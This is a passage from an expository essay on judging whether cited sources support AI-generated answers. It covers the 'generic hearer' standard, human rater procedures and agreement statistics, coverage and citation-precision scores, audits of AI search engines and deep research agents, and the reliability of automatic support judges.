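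The rule has to apply to each part of a sentence. Suppose a patient's notes record that she took a certain drug, and the hearer knows that this drug can damage the liver. In the sentence "She took a drug that can damage the liver", the notes support only "She took a drug", and the rest comes from the hearer's own knowledge.

Worledge and colleagues describe a similar division in existing practice. People and software are supposed to exclude outside information when they judge whether a source supports a sentence, but they may draw on different background knowledge when they interpret the two texts. The boundary is blurry, because deciding that "Adams" is John Adams means interpreting a name, but a reader may use a historical fact to do it. Still, the rule gives sensible results on most of the examples above, unlike "make no further assumptions".

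### Relatives of the generic hearer

The generic hearer most closely resembles the reader in definitions of textual entailment. The first entailment contest defined one text as entailing another if people would typically interpret the first in a way that lets them infer the second. For the third contest, Giampiccolo and colleagues described a human being with "common background knowledge" who could infer that the second text was "most likely true". They gave examples of this knowledge, such as that a country's capital lies in that country and that a prime minister is a citizen of the state they govern. The definition of the generic hearer gives less guidance about what the hearer knows.

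Korman and colleagues objected to a later version of this definition, under which a typical reader "would infer" that the second text is most probably true. They dropped "most probably" because of the raffle example. They dropped "would infer" because of a text about a man enjoying a relaxing bath. It entails that he doesn't have ablutophobia, an extreme fear of bathing, but almost no reader would think of that. Korman and colleagues therefore ask what a typical reader "would be justified in inferring".

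The change matters for "no evidence of harm". The attribution definition depends on what a generic hearer *will* affirm. If that is a prediction about ordinary people, and most of them would equate "no evidence of harm" with "safe", then a sentence that makes this mistake counts as attributable. Using what the hearer would be justified in affirming avoids this problem. It seems best to read "generic" as including competence, although this isn't explicit in the definition.

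The two standards still differ in strictness. For Korman and colleagues, a text stating that most passengers survived a crash entails that some died, since a writer who knew that everyone had survived would have said so. A rater who may not add further assumptions should reject that inference. Rejecting it is safer for a citation, because the writer may not have known what happened to the other passengers.

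English libel law has a similar imagined person, the "ordinary reasonable reader", whose understanding fixes what a published statement means. This reader is a closer parallel to the generic hearer than the reasonable person in negligence cases, who sets a standard for conduct. In *Stocker (Appellant) v Stocker (Respondent)*, Nicola Stocker's former husband sued her for writing on Facebook that he had tried to strangle her. The trial judge started from dictionary definitions of "strangle", which Lord Kerr (2019) ruled was a mistake. He held that an ordinary reader of a Facebook post would have understood her to mean that her husband had grasped her by the throat, not that he had tried to kill her.

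The judgment supports the choice of a hearer over a dictionary or a logical formula. A press summary from the UK Supreme Court notes that the trial judge's method made "he strangled me" a less serious accusation than "he tried to strangle me", which no ordinary reader would accept. The case also shows that imagining a reader doesn't prevent disagreement. The Court of Appeal had considered the same words and dismissed Mrs Stocker's appeal because it thought the trial judge had used the dictionary only as a check. Courts resolve such disagreements through procedure. The European Audiovisual Observatory's account of the case explains that a court has to settle on a single meaning even when a statement has several plausible ones. The attribution definition also calls for a single verdict, but it provides no higher authority to settle disagreements.

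Relevance Theory, the school of linguistics that explicatures come from, describes a very different hearer. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson set out to describe how real people understand speech. In their account, a listener considers interpretations in the order they come to mind and stops at the first one relevant enough to be worth the effort. Robyn Carston argued that listeners need this kind of inference even to work out what a speaker has stated explicitly.

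This quick and cooperative listener is well suited to working out that "he was 25" is about Harrison, but badly suited to checking a citation, because someone who stops at the first satisfying interpretation will miss a dropped "may". The definition needs a hearer who interprets the answer generously and then compares it strictly with the source. Rashkin and colleagues noticed that real people find this switch difficult. Raters may forgive an unclear sentence if the source in front of them fills the gap, so the researchers hid the source until each rater had decided whether the output made sense.

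### Does a specialist text need a specialist hearer?

Rashkin and colleagues mostly avoided specialist texts and told raters to set aside any item that took expert knowledge to judge. Their example is a question about the Krebs cycle, a series of chemical reactions in cells, with a table of enzymes and reaction types as the source. Excluding such items is reasonable for a study of general question answering, but it removes the kind of source that a doctor or a security analyst relies on.

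Judging attribution still required some expertise. One system wrote that the baseball player Manny Trillo had 1,780 hits and 1,562 stolen bases. In the source table, 1,780 is the number of games he played and 1,562 is his number of hits. The column headings are abbreviations such as "G" and "H", so a reader who doesn't know baseball would find both numbers in the table and might well accept the sentence.

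Korman and colleagues deal with expertise by making entailment relative to a group of readers. "Ferrous sulfate heptahydrate is green" entails "FeSO₄·7H₂O is green" for chemists, who know that both names refer to the same compound, but not for people without training in chemistry. Similarly, for New Zealanders, "Phil Rudd is from Tauranga" entails that he is from New Zealand, but it doesn't for the many people who have never heard of the city. Applied to attribution, this approach would replace "a generic hearer" with "a generic member of group *G*", and anyone who reported a score would have to name the group.

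Libel law offers a way to choose the group. In *Stocker*, according to the legal publisher SCC Online, the court held that the hypothetical reader is someone who would read the publication. A cited answer complicates this because the answer and its source may have different readers. For example, a chatbot may answer a patient using a trial report written for researchers. If the hearer of both texts is a patient, "no evidence of harm" may seem to support "safe". If the hearer of both is a researcher, the verdict may rest on a technical sense of the answer that the patient never had in mind.

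The most sensible approach is probably to interpret the source as its intended readers would and the answer as the person who asked would. A specialist who knows both audiences can then judge whether the source supports the answer. By this standard, the trial report doesn't support "safe", because the patient would understand the word as a guarantee, which the report doesn't provide.

This is a drawback for lay readers, because citations are partly meant to let people check a statement without having to trust whoever wrote it. A patient who follows a link to a trial report can't repeat the specialist's judgement, so the link only indicates that an expert would agree. That is still useful, but the patient has to trust the expert as well as the source.

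A system can reduce this problem by also citing the connecting knowledge, since the definition allows *P* to contain several passages. For the sentence about Tylenol, it could cite the product's label, which lists the active ingredients, along with the source on drowsiness. A patient who had never heard of paracetamol could then follow both links. This works when the reader lacks a name or a definition, but much less well for the trial report, where the reader lacks practice in interpreting trials. In that case, the chatbot would do better to write that the trial found no evidence of harm and give the number of patients.

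## How trained human raters apply the test

The generic hearer is not a real person, so Rashkin and colleagues had nine paid, full-time annotators in Hyderabad, India, rate the outputs. All were native speakers of Indian English, and none had a background in linguistics. Five of them judged each output, and the majority verdict was the result.

Training started with a pilot of 50 to 100 items, in which the annotators had to justify every verdict in writing. The researchers checked the justifications for common mistakes and revised the instructions. Later, the annotators collected cases they found hard, and the researchers ruled on them and expanded the guidelines to cover recurring patterns. By the end, the raters shared a set of rulings that aren't in the definition, so they probably agreed with each other more than untrained readers would.

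### Two questions, with the source hidden at first

In the first stage, a rater sees the output and any earlier conversation, but not the source, and judges whether all of the information is "interpretable to you". If the rater answers no, the rating of that item ends. Otherwise, the rater sees the source and decides whether it fully supports everything in the output.

One training example shows why the source is hidden from raters. A news summary begins, "the project is hoped to open at the former arts centre, la llotja", and later mentions "the museum" and "the city" without identifying any of them. A rater who could see the article would know which project and which city were meant, and might not notice that the summary doesn't say. Rashkin and colleagues found that hiding the source was crucial for keeping raters strict.

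Raters could also flag items they couldn't judge, for instance because the text was garbled or the source needed expert knowledge. Flagged items didn't count toward the scores. They were rare on most datasets but reached 8.5% for one chatbot.

### Scores for systems and for human writers

The raters judged 200 outputs from each system on four datasets. They also judged the human-written reference texts, which researchers normally treat as the right answers. The second percentage below covers only outputs that passed the first stage.

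| Task and dataset | Who or what wrote the text | Understandable | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions in a conversation (QReCC) | Trained models, with the document | 98–99% | 87–88% |
| | Trained models, without the document | 58–60% | 22–25% |
| | People | 99% | 87.8% |
| Chat about Wikipedia topics (Wizard of Wikipedia) | Ordinary trained model | 98.4% | 39.8% |
| | Same kind of model, steered towards the source | 99.5% | 92.4% |
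| | People | 100% | 15.6% |
| News summaries (CNN/DM) | Program that copies sentences | 90% | 99.4% |
| | Model that writes its own sentences | 90% | 87.2% |
| | People | 86% | 54.1% |
| Descriptions of tables (ToTTo) | Five models | 79–91% | 85–89% |
| | People | 84% | 91.0% |

These systems are now outdated, so the figures are useful mainly as a check on the method. The clearest check is to compare the question-answering models' results with and without the document. Removing it cut the share of supported replies from about 87% to below 26%. Fewer replies were understandable too, so only about 15% of the smaller model's replies passed both stages (0.578 × 0.252). Those replies passed even though the model never had the document, because the raters judged whether the document supported a reply and could not see what the model had used.

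On the chat dataset, raters judged 15.6% of the human replies to be supported, compared with 39.8% for an ordinary model trained on the same data. The crowd workers who wrote the human replies had a Wikipedia passage to draw on, but their job was to be engaging as well as informative, and they could add whatever they liked. A low score therefore doesn't mean that they made things up. One of them, asked about Kentucky, replied that their parents came from there, which may well be true but is something no encyclopaedia passage could support.

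The news references come from highlights that journalists wrote to accompany their articles. Rashkin and colleagues suspect that these highlights sometimes draw on a photo or headline, or, as in the Blackpool summary, on what regular readers already know. A reference answer in the QReCC data fails for a similar reason. It correctly gives 1945 as the year of the musical *Carousel*, but the passage supplied with it doesn't contain the year.

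The low scores mean that people drew on more than the source they were given when they wrote these texts. A system trained to imitate the texts learns to add details without learning where those details came from. Similarity to a human reference is also a poor measure of attribution on these datasets, because the references themselves contain unsupported details.

### How far the raters agreed

Percentages like these would be worth little if a second panel gave quite different verdicts. Counting how often raters agree isn't enough, because two people who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time by luck. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

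$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here *D*ₒ is the observed rate of disagreement, and *D*ₑ is the rate expected if the same verdicts were assigned at random. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two raters each pass 90% of answers. By chance they would agree on 82% (0.9² + 0.1²) and disagree on 18%. If they disagree on 9%, alpha is 1 − 0.09/0.18, or 0.5, even though they agree on 91% of answers.

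Alpha for whether the source supports the output was 0.69 for news summaries, 0.74 for tables, 0.76 for conversational questions and 0.79 for Wikipedia chat. Pairs of raters gave the same verdict 88% to 92% of the time. All four alpha values fall between about 0.67 and 0.8, a range that a common rule of thumb treats as good enough for tentative conclusions, while values above 0.8 count as reliable. The four values also exclude flagged items and outputs that raters found unclear, which are presumably some of the harder ones. Alpha for the first question, whether the text was understandable, ranged from 0.46 for summaries to 0.91 for conversational questions.

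The raters got faster with practice, partly because they no longer had to type out their reasons. A verdict on a conversational reply took 375 seconds in the pilot and 73 by the end. Summaries took longest, at 687 seconds in the pilot and 264 by the end. At that final speed, evaluating one system with five verdicts on each of 200 summaries takes about 73 hours of work.

A project lead on the annotation team also rechecked some of the verdicts and approved 96% to 99% of those, depending on the task. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the team was auditing itself and the lowest rate came from the task with by far the largest sample (26% of verdicts, against 4% and 7%). Rashkin and colleagues consider that rate the most representative.

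### Where experts were stricter

Two of the researchers then served as experts, independently rating 50 conversational replies and 50 news summaries. They discussed the items until they agreed, and could mark an item as one where either verdict was acceptable. On support, alpha between the raters and this expert consensus was 0.54 for the replies and 0.61 for the summaries. The raters agreed with each other more than with the experts, and when raters and experts differed, the experts were usually harsher.

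Most disputes over support in the conversational replies concerned names. When a user asked which charity John Mayer works for, the system replied that John Mayer created the "Back to You" fund in 2002. The raters accepted this, but the experts didn't, because the passage credits the fund to "mayer" with no first name. The experts' reading seems too strict, since the same passage mentions that the fund auctions "exclusive john mayer items". They had a better case in the John Adams example, where the passage names a second Adams.

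The raters weren't always lenient about names either. Another reply stated that Ann Veneman, a former US agriculture secretary, received an award in 2009, and its source called her only "she" and "veneman". Three of the five raters rejected the reply, even though "mayer" and "adams" had passed.

Raters and experts agreed least on whether summaries were understandable, with an alpha of −0.04, slightly worse than chance. In one summary that the raters accepted and the experts rejected, a Dr Russell promises that anyone can improve their "tasting skills" in four hours, with no mention of what they would be tasting.

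A slightly lenient standard is good enough for ranking systems, as long as raters apply it equally to all of them. But the raters' percentages are probably somewhat too high as estimates of the share of citations a reader can rely on.

### Specialists judging their own fields

Those experts knew the test well but had no special knowledge of music or American history. Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *ExpertQA*, instead recruited 484 subject experts from 32 fields, each with formal training and at least three years of work in their field. The participants wrote questions from their professional lives and then judged, sentence by sentence, how well the cited evidence supported the answers of six AI systems. Evaluating an answer took 13.83 minutes on average, including rating its other qualities and rewriting it to correct it. Support was incomplete for around 35% of claims in medicine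 and 31% in law, though the systems date from 2023.

Subject knowledge could make the specialists more lenient. One answer advised adding "baking soda (sodium bicarbonate) or calcium carbonate" to water that is too acidic. According to the source, alkalis raise the pH, but the only one of these two it named was baking soda. The specialist marked the sentence as completely supported because it is common knowledge in chemistry that calcium carbonate is an alkali. As with Tylenol and paracetamol, a rater without that knowledge would have to reject the sentence.

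Only one specialist judged each claim in *ExpertQA*, so we can't tell whether a second would have agreed, as Malaviya and colleagues acknowledge. As a partial check, they reviewed answers to 60 questions in engineering and 60 in medicine, fields they knew themselves, and agreed with more than 85% of the verdicts on most properties. They were reviewing existing labels, though, which usually produces more agreement than rating from scratch.

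There is some reason to doubt the labels. In *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) tested eight automatic scorers on several sets of human verdicts, measuring how often each scorer ranked a supported sentence above an unsupported one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best scorer reached 0.90 on a set of short factual claims but only 0.62 on *ExpertQA*. The specialists who labelled *ExpertQA* may have relied on knowledge that isn't in the text, or many of the labels may be wrong. With one verdict per claim, the scores alone can't show which explanation is right.

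### Carelessness or real ambiguity

Some disagreements are plain mistakes. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, studied about 11,000 verdicts by assessors trained by NIST, the US standards institute. The assessors chose between full, partial and no support. One assessor found no support for a sentence saying that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the passage gives both ages. An assessor also rated a sentence about Swift and Harry Styles as fully supported by a passage that provided no support. Thakur and colleagues suspect that assessors sometimes judged from memory.

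They also had a new person re-judge 537 cases in which an assessor and the language model GPT-4o had disagreed. Where the assessor had worked from scratch, the new judge agreed with the assessor 31% of the time and with GPT-4o 51% of the time. A trained person's verdict is therefore not automatically correct, though the result doesn't show that assessors are usually wrong, since it covers only disputed cases and relies on a single extra judge.

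A newer evaluation, described in *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. The organisers collected 17,071 human verdicts on cited reports. GPT-5 Mini, a small language model, reproduced a sample of them with precision and recall of about 0.81. The organisers also checked a few of the verdicts by hand and agreed with the assessors to a similar degree. They want more research into how reliable the labels are.

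Other disagreements would survive any amount of care. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tried to count both kinds in 1,749 human-labelled items from 14 datasets. Four language models judged every item, and further automatic checks picked out 344 where a model had a well-argued case against the human label. Two researchers then examined each of these, at about four minutes per item. They initially agreed on only 52.4%. After a second look, the 344 divided as follows:

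| Finding | Items | Share of all 1,749 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 159 | 9.1% |
| Human label wrong | 117 | 6.7% |
| Model wrong | 68 | 3.9% |

The true share of ambiguous items is probably higher. Ambiguous items went undetected if all four models happened to match the human label. An earlier filter had also removed about 42% of the original examples, mostly statements that were unclear on their own. The largest group of ambiguous items, 38%, involved incomplete or indirect sources, including sources that omit a person's full name, as with Mayer and Veneman. Of 100 items from *ExpertQA*, 14 were ambiguous, and at least seven labeled "not supported" were actually supported. So both explanations for the poor scores on that dataset seem partly true.

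The remedy for a disagreement between raters depends on its cause. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) separates cases where the instructions are incomplete from cases where the item itself lacks the information needed for a verdict. The Veneman case is of the first kind, because a rule about surnames would settle it. But if a source doesn't specify whether three film running times all refer to the theatrical editions, no rule can settle the question. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement, describes an earlier scheme that also lists sloppy work and subjectivity as causes. Better checking is the remedy for sloppy work, but it won't help when a sentence has two reasonable readings.

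Raters can often tell when their judgments are uncertain. In *VeriTrail* (2025), alpha fell to 0.38 on claims where at least one rater had reported being unsure. Some disagreements in that study were errors, and others were reasonable differences in interpretation. For *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025), professional linguists marked summary sentences as ambiguous or not, and two experts reviewed their answers. Agreement in the final dataset was about 0.73 on Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance. So trained people can identify ambiguity fairly consistently, at least with a review step.

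### What a majority vote hides

The reply about Ann Veneman failed by three votes to two. Another reply, about the albums of the rock band The Verve, failed five to nothing because it only repeated an earlier turn of the conversation. Each counts as one failure in the final score.

For close cases, the result depends heavily on who happens to be on the panel. Suppose 60% of all suitable raters would pass an item. The probability that at least three of five randomly chosen raters pass it is

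$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, 0.6^{k}\, 0.4^{5-k} \approx 0.68$$

so about a third of panels would reject it. If 90% of raters would pass the item, the probability is 0.99. Voting therefore removes occasional slips very well, but it turns a real division of opinion into something close to a coin toss and then records the outcome as a fact. Across 200 outputs much of this averages out. It matters more when someone relies on a single verdict, or trains software on them one by one.

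A three-level scale doesn't fix this. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026), "partial support" means that the source supports only part of the sentence. It doesn't cover cases where an assessor can't decide whether "Adams" is John Adams, and the scale has no other label for them.

Raters who share the same background knowledge may all miss that a source doesn't fully support a claim. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, found an example in an existing dataset. Every rater accepted a summary that said an article was about the 2014 Booker Prize, but the passage mentioned only the prize's 46th year, so a reader needs outside knowledge to work out the date. Raters who all lack the relevant knowledge may instead find a summary unclear when other readers would understand it. The raters in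 Hyderabad found a summary unclear because it said a football club's "kit man" kept "a clean sheet", and Rashkin and colleagues note that people who follow football might have judged it differently.

Publishing the split of votes would help with the first problem, and Rashkin and colleagues suggest that later users of the method separate unanimous cases from ambiguous ones. The Booker example needs a separate label. Ding, Luo and colleagues use "Out-Dependent" for a sentence that the source supports only in combination with outside knowledge, and raters must link to a web page that supplies that knowledge. In their main example, an article reports that the golfer Jack Nicklaus won his sixth green jacket in 1986, and a summary credits him with six Masters titles. The article supports the summary only if the reader knows that the Masters winner gets a green jacket.

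About 9% of the 2,044 summary sentences they examined got this label, and fewer than 1% had ambiguous wording. For GPT-5, the two labels together covered 16% of sentences, while only 6% were unsupported or contradicted the source. If that pattern holds for newer models, borderline sentences will make up a growing share of what raters have to judge. Raters still have to decide when the label applies, because Ding, Luo and colleagues treat knowledge of the language as part of every source, and a golfer could argue that "green jacket" is another term for a Masters title.

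## Scoring cited answers, by people and by software

A rater gives a verdict on one sentence or one short text, but a chatbot's answer may contain a dozen statements and twenty links. Rashkin and colleagues failed a whole output if any part of it lacked support. Many later researchers count instead, using two scores:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{statements that their citations fully support}}{\text{statements that need support}}$$

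$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{\text{citations that support their statement}}{\text{all citations}}$$

Here is how a short answer about paracetamol might score, with letters for the pages it cites:

| Statement | Citations | Full support? |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who weigh 50 kilograms or more can take up to 4 grams in 24 hours. | A supports it | Yes |
| Many cold remedies also contain paracetamol. | B and C each support it | Yes |
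| An overdose can damage the liver. | D supports it | Yes |
| Soluble tablets contain a lot of salt. | E only explains how to dissolve them | No |

Coverage is 3/4, or 0.75, and citation precision is 4/5, or 0.80.

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined the scores this way but called coverage "citation recall". They required support for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. They exempted only questions to the user and a system's remarks about itself.

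They also needed a rule for pages that support only part of a sentence. In their example, a sentence says that cycling improves heart health and lowers cholesterol, and cites one page for each benefit. Neither page supports the whole sentence, but together they do, so both citations count as correct. A page that supports only part of a sentence doesn't count if another citation supports the whole sentence alone, or if the cited pages together still don't support all of it.

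### Better scores for worse answers

The quickest way to improve the scores of the paracetamol answer is to delete its last sentence, which raises both to 1.0. But soluble paracetamol often does contain a lot of salt, which a patient with high blood pressure would want to know. The chatbot's only mistake was citing the wrong page. Adding ten more sentences copied from page A, each with a correct link, would also raise both scores, to about 0.93 (13/14 and 14/15), while leaving the unsupported sentence in place.

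Other tricks raise one score at the expense of the other. A chatbot that attached every page of a hospital's website to every sentence would probably get high coverage and terrible precision. If it kept only its safest link, precision would be 1.0 and coverage 0.25. Liu and colleagues therefore also report the harmonic mean of the two scores, called F1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{coverage}}{\text{precision} + \text{coverage}}$$

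F1 is 0.77 for the original answer and 0.40 for the version with one link. It doesn't guard against deletion or padding, because these raise both precision and recall.

Copying text from a source also raises both coverage and precision. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) used ALCE, their software for scoring cited answers, on a set of ambiguous factual questions. They submitted the best-matching Wikipedia passage as the answer, with a citation to itself. It scored 99.4% on both measures, while the ChatGPT of the time reached 73.6% coverage. The first two sentences of the passage scored 98.7% but contained only 18.9% of the short answers that the questions called for, against 40.4% for ChatGPT. Because an answer can get high citation scores without answering the question, ALCE also reports correctness and fluency.

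### AI search engines in 2023

Liu and colleagues put 1,450 questions to each of four AI search engines in February and March 2023. The questions came from sources including Google users, Reddit, how-to articles and the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford. Thirty-four trained annotators used the "according to" test to judge support and rated how useful each answer seemed on a scale from 1 to 5.

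| Engine | Coverage | Citation precision | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

The averages are the best-known result, but YouChat pulls the first one down a long way. Without it, average coverage would be 65%.

More worryingly, people gave the highest ratings to the engine with the worst citations and the lowest to the one with the best precision. The correlation between precision and usefulness is −0.96, though the exact figure means little with only four engines. Liu and colleagues have a plausible explanation for why it is negative. Engines that copied or closely paraphrased web pages got high precision, since a page nearly always supports its own words, but the copied text didn't always answer the question. For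 example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied material about biological evolution.

### Deep research agents in 2026

The systems in that audit are long out of date. Much of the recent work covers deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report with citations. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that citation accuracy on the DeepResearch Bench test ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On a second test, DRACO, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. In 2026, Xu and colleagues found insufficient support for about 11% of 98,020 small claims, as *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) reports.

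Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 language models as deep research agents on 130 questions from DeepResearch Bench and another test. Their software splits each report into sentences, pairs each sentence with its links, downloads the pages and gives every pair three scores of 0 or 1:

- **Link Works** is 1 if the page loads.
- **Relevant Content** is 1 if a language model judges the page to be on the same topic as the sentence.
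- **Fact Check** is 1 if a language model judges that the page bears out the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence.

These are the results for eight of the models:

| Model | Link Works | Relevant Content | Fact Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
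| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

A reader who clicks a link and glances at the page will usually find that it works and is on the right topic, whether or not it supports the sentence citing it. Newer models weren't reliably better, since Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both scored lower on Fact Check than Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

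The Fact Check scores probably underestimate citation precision. The software judges each link separately, so both links in the cycling example would fail. It also pairs a link at the end of a passage with every uncited sentence before it, including some that the link may not be meant to cover. And the judge gives a 0 in uncertain cases. Onweller and colleagues calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand, a small check for a study with thousands of pairs. These problems affect all the models, though, so they don't explain the gap between 77% and 39%.

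In a second experiment, Onweller and colleagues varied how many tool calls a model could make while researching. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, Fact Check fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. The other two scores stayed above 92%. The Fact Check scores at 2 calls may rest on few citations, because a model that searches only twice has little to cite, but Opus 4.6's score also fell fairly steadily between 10 and 150 calls. They think models mix up facts from different pages when they have too many to combine, in which case a longer list of references is no reason to trust a report more.

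One group reports 78% to 94% and another 39% to 77%, even though they share some of their questions. The models differ, but so do the judges and the rules for pairing sentences with links.

### How software judges support

People are too slow to check thousands of citations, so most of these figures come from an automatic judge, a program that decides whether a source supports a statement. One common kind is an entailment classifier, a model trained on pairs of texts that people have labelled according to whether the first entails the second. ALCE uses an 11-billion-parameter classifier called TRUE, which takes a passage and a sentence and outputs 1 if the passage entails the sentence and 0 if not.

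Some methods split the text into small facts and have a classifier or a person check each one, as FactScore did with the rearranged stories.

The third approach is to prompt a general language model. Ding and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a claim, its evidence and the user's question, and told it to reply with a single number from 0 to 1, where 1 meant the evidence directly supported every factual element of the claim. This approach needs no special training, but it costs much more per verdict.

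ALCE shows how verdicts from a classifier become scores for a whole answer. Schreieder and colleagues found 300 different metrics in their survey but only two evaluation frameworks that more than one study had used, and ALCE was one of them. It works like this:

1. Split the answer into sentences and list the passages that each one cites. A sentence can cite up to three passages of 100 words.
2. Join the passages cited for a sentence and run the classifier on the joined text and the sentence. If the output is 1, the sentence has full support. A sentence without citations scores 0.
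3. Average over the sentences to get coverage.
4. For each citation of a supported sentence, run the classifier on that passage alone, then on the sentence's other passages without it.
5. Score the citation 0 if it is irrelevant or if its sentence lacks full support, and 1 otherwise. Average over the citations to get precision.

Let *φ*(*p*, *s*) be the classifier's output for passage *p* and sentence *s*, and let *C* be all the passages that *s* cites. A citation *c* is irrelevant if and only if

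$$\varphi(c, s) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \varphi(C \setminus \{c\},\, s) = 1$$

In other words, the passage can't support the sentence alone, and the others can support it without this one.

The rule goes wrong when sources overlap. Suppose the cycling sentence cites two pages about the heart and one about cholesterol. Neither heart page supports the whole sentence alone, and if either is removed, the other two pages still support it, so ALCE marks both heart pages as irrelevant. Precision is 1/3, yet removing both heart pages would leave half the sentence unsupported. Under Liu and colleagues' rule, all three citations count and precision is 1. Gao and colleagues knew about this problem but found no model that could reliably recognise partial support.

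*ALiiCE* (2024) describes a related error with links in the middle of a sentence. If one linked page supports the whole sentence and another supports only the clause before its link, ALCE counts the second link as redundant, although a reader would find it reasonable.

Gao and colleagues compared ALCE's verdicts with those of paid annotators on a sample of answers. The two agreed 85.1% of the time on whether a sentence had full support and 77.6% on whether a citation was good. The annotators accepted about a third of the citations that ALCE marked as irrelevant. ALCE's average scores for each system were still close to the annotators', because errors in both directions partly cancelled out.

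The judge's errors cancel out less well when its scores are used to select a system. In one experiment, ChatGPT wrote four answers to each question and the software kept the one with the highest automatic coverage. On the ambiguous factual questions, this raised automatic coverage by 8.6 percentage points (75.3% to 83.9%) but human-rated coverage by only 4.6 (74.7% to 79.3%). Nearly half of the apparent improvement came from picking answers that the classifier overrated. Developers who train a model against an automatic judge can expect the same problem, probably in a worse form.

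### Putting the judges to the test

*AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) combines human verdicts from seven datasets, including Liu and colleagues' search engine verdicts and *ExpertQA*, into one yes-or-no test of whether a cited source supports a claim. Half of the test items are supported, so guessing gets about 50%. The measure is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no". GPT-3.5 scored around 80% after Li and colleagues trained it on the task, and several much smaller models did about as well.

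They then examined more than 300 errors that GPT-3.5 made without this training. About two thirds came from missing a detail or failing to draw a simple inference. Another 26.8% arose because the annotators had read the whole web page, while the model received only the extract they had copied from it. Some of these "errors" may therefore be correct verdicts on the extract.

The models in that study are old, but Ding and colleagues used four of its datasets for their 2026 audit, along with newer judges. They wanted to know whether a judge that works well on one dataset can be trusted on another. Their measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If *f* is the judge's score, *x*⁺ a random supported item and *x*⁻ a random unsupported one, then

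$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr\big(f(x^{+}) > f(x^{-})\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr\big(f(x^{+}) = f(x^{-})\big)$$

A perfect judge gets 1, and one that guesses gets 0.5. Some of the eight scorers only measure resemblance. The simplest counts shared words, and BERTScore compares the vectors of the words in the two texts, so that words with similar meanings can match. Others are trained to detect support, such as entailment classifiers and MiniCheck, a model built for checking claims against documents. The table shows four of the eight, with a fifth dataset, HAGRID, that Ding and colleagues added as an outside check:

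| Dataset | Shared words | BERTScore | Entailment classifier | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA (short claims) | 0.634 | 0.692 | 0.904 | 0.884 |
| Liu and colleagues' search engines | 0.818 | 0.838 | 0.822 | 0.783 |
| *ExpertQA* | 0.539 | 0.569 | 0.565 | 0.577 |
| LFQA (long answers) | 0.802 | 0.909 | 0.531 | 0.852 |
| HAGRID (long answers) | 0.752 | 0.793 | 0.800 | 0.791 |

The entailment classifier was the best of the eight on short claims but close to guessing on LFQA, where even counting shared words did much better. LFQA has only 168 test items, but the gap between the classifier and BERTScore (0.378) is far too large to be due to chance. Letting the classifier process twice as much text didn't help. The failure is specific to this model, since another entailment classifier, trained on different data, scored 0.720.

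Long sources may explain part of the difference in scores, but not all of it. Sources average 321 words in LFQA and 103 in AttributedQA, while HAGRID's are short quotes. But when Ding and colleagues compared sources of similar length, the classifier still scored 0.934 on AttributedQA and 0.597 on ExpertQA. Long answers can't be the cause, because HAGRID also has them and the same classifier did best there.

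BERTScore probably does well on LFQA because the unsupported sentences in that dataset look quite different from their sources, so its success there doesn't show that measuring resemblance is as good as checking support. On VitaminC, a set of short claims that people edited to change their meaning, BERTScore fell to 0.596, while the entailment classifier scored 0.811. A measure of resemblance would be a poor way to catch a dose with one wrong digit.

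MiniCheck was the most consistent of the eight scorers across the four datasets from *AttributionBench*, with an AUROC averaging 0.044 below that of the best scorer for each dataset. It still did worse than BERTScore on the search engine answers, and it came first on only 6 of the 17 datasets that Ding and colleagues examined in all. Picking the scorer with the best average on three of the four datasets and using it on the fourth gave an AUROC 0.172 below the best available, so a good average on other datasets was a poor guide. Ding and colleagues recommend testing judges on a sample of human verdicts from the data at hand.

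### Language models agree with each other more than with people

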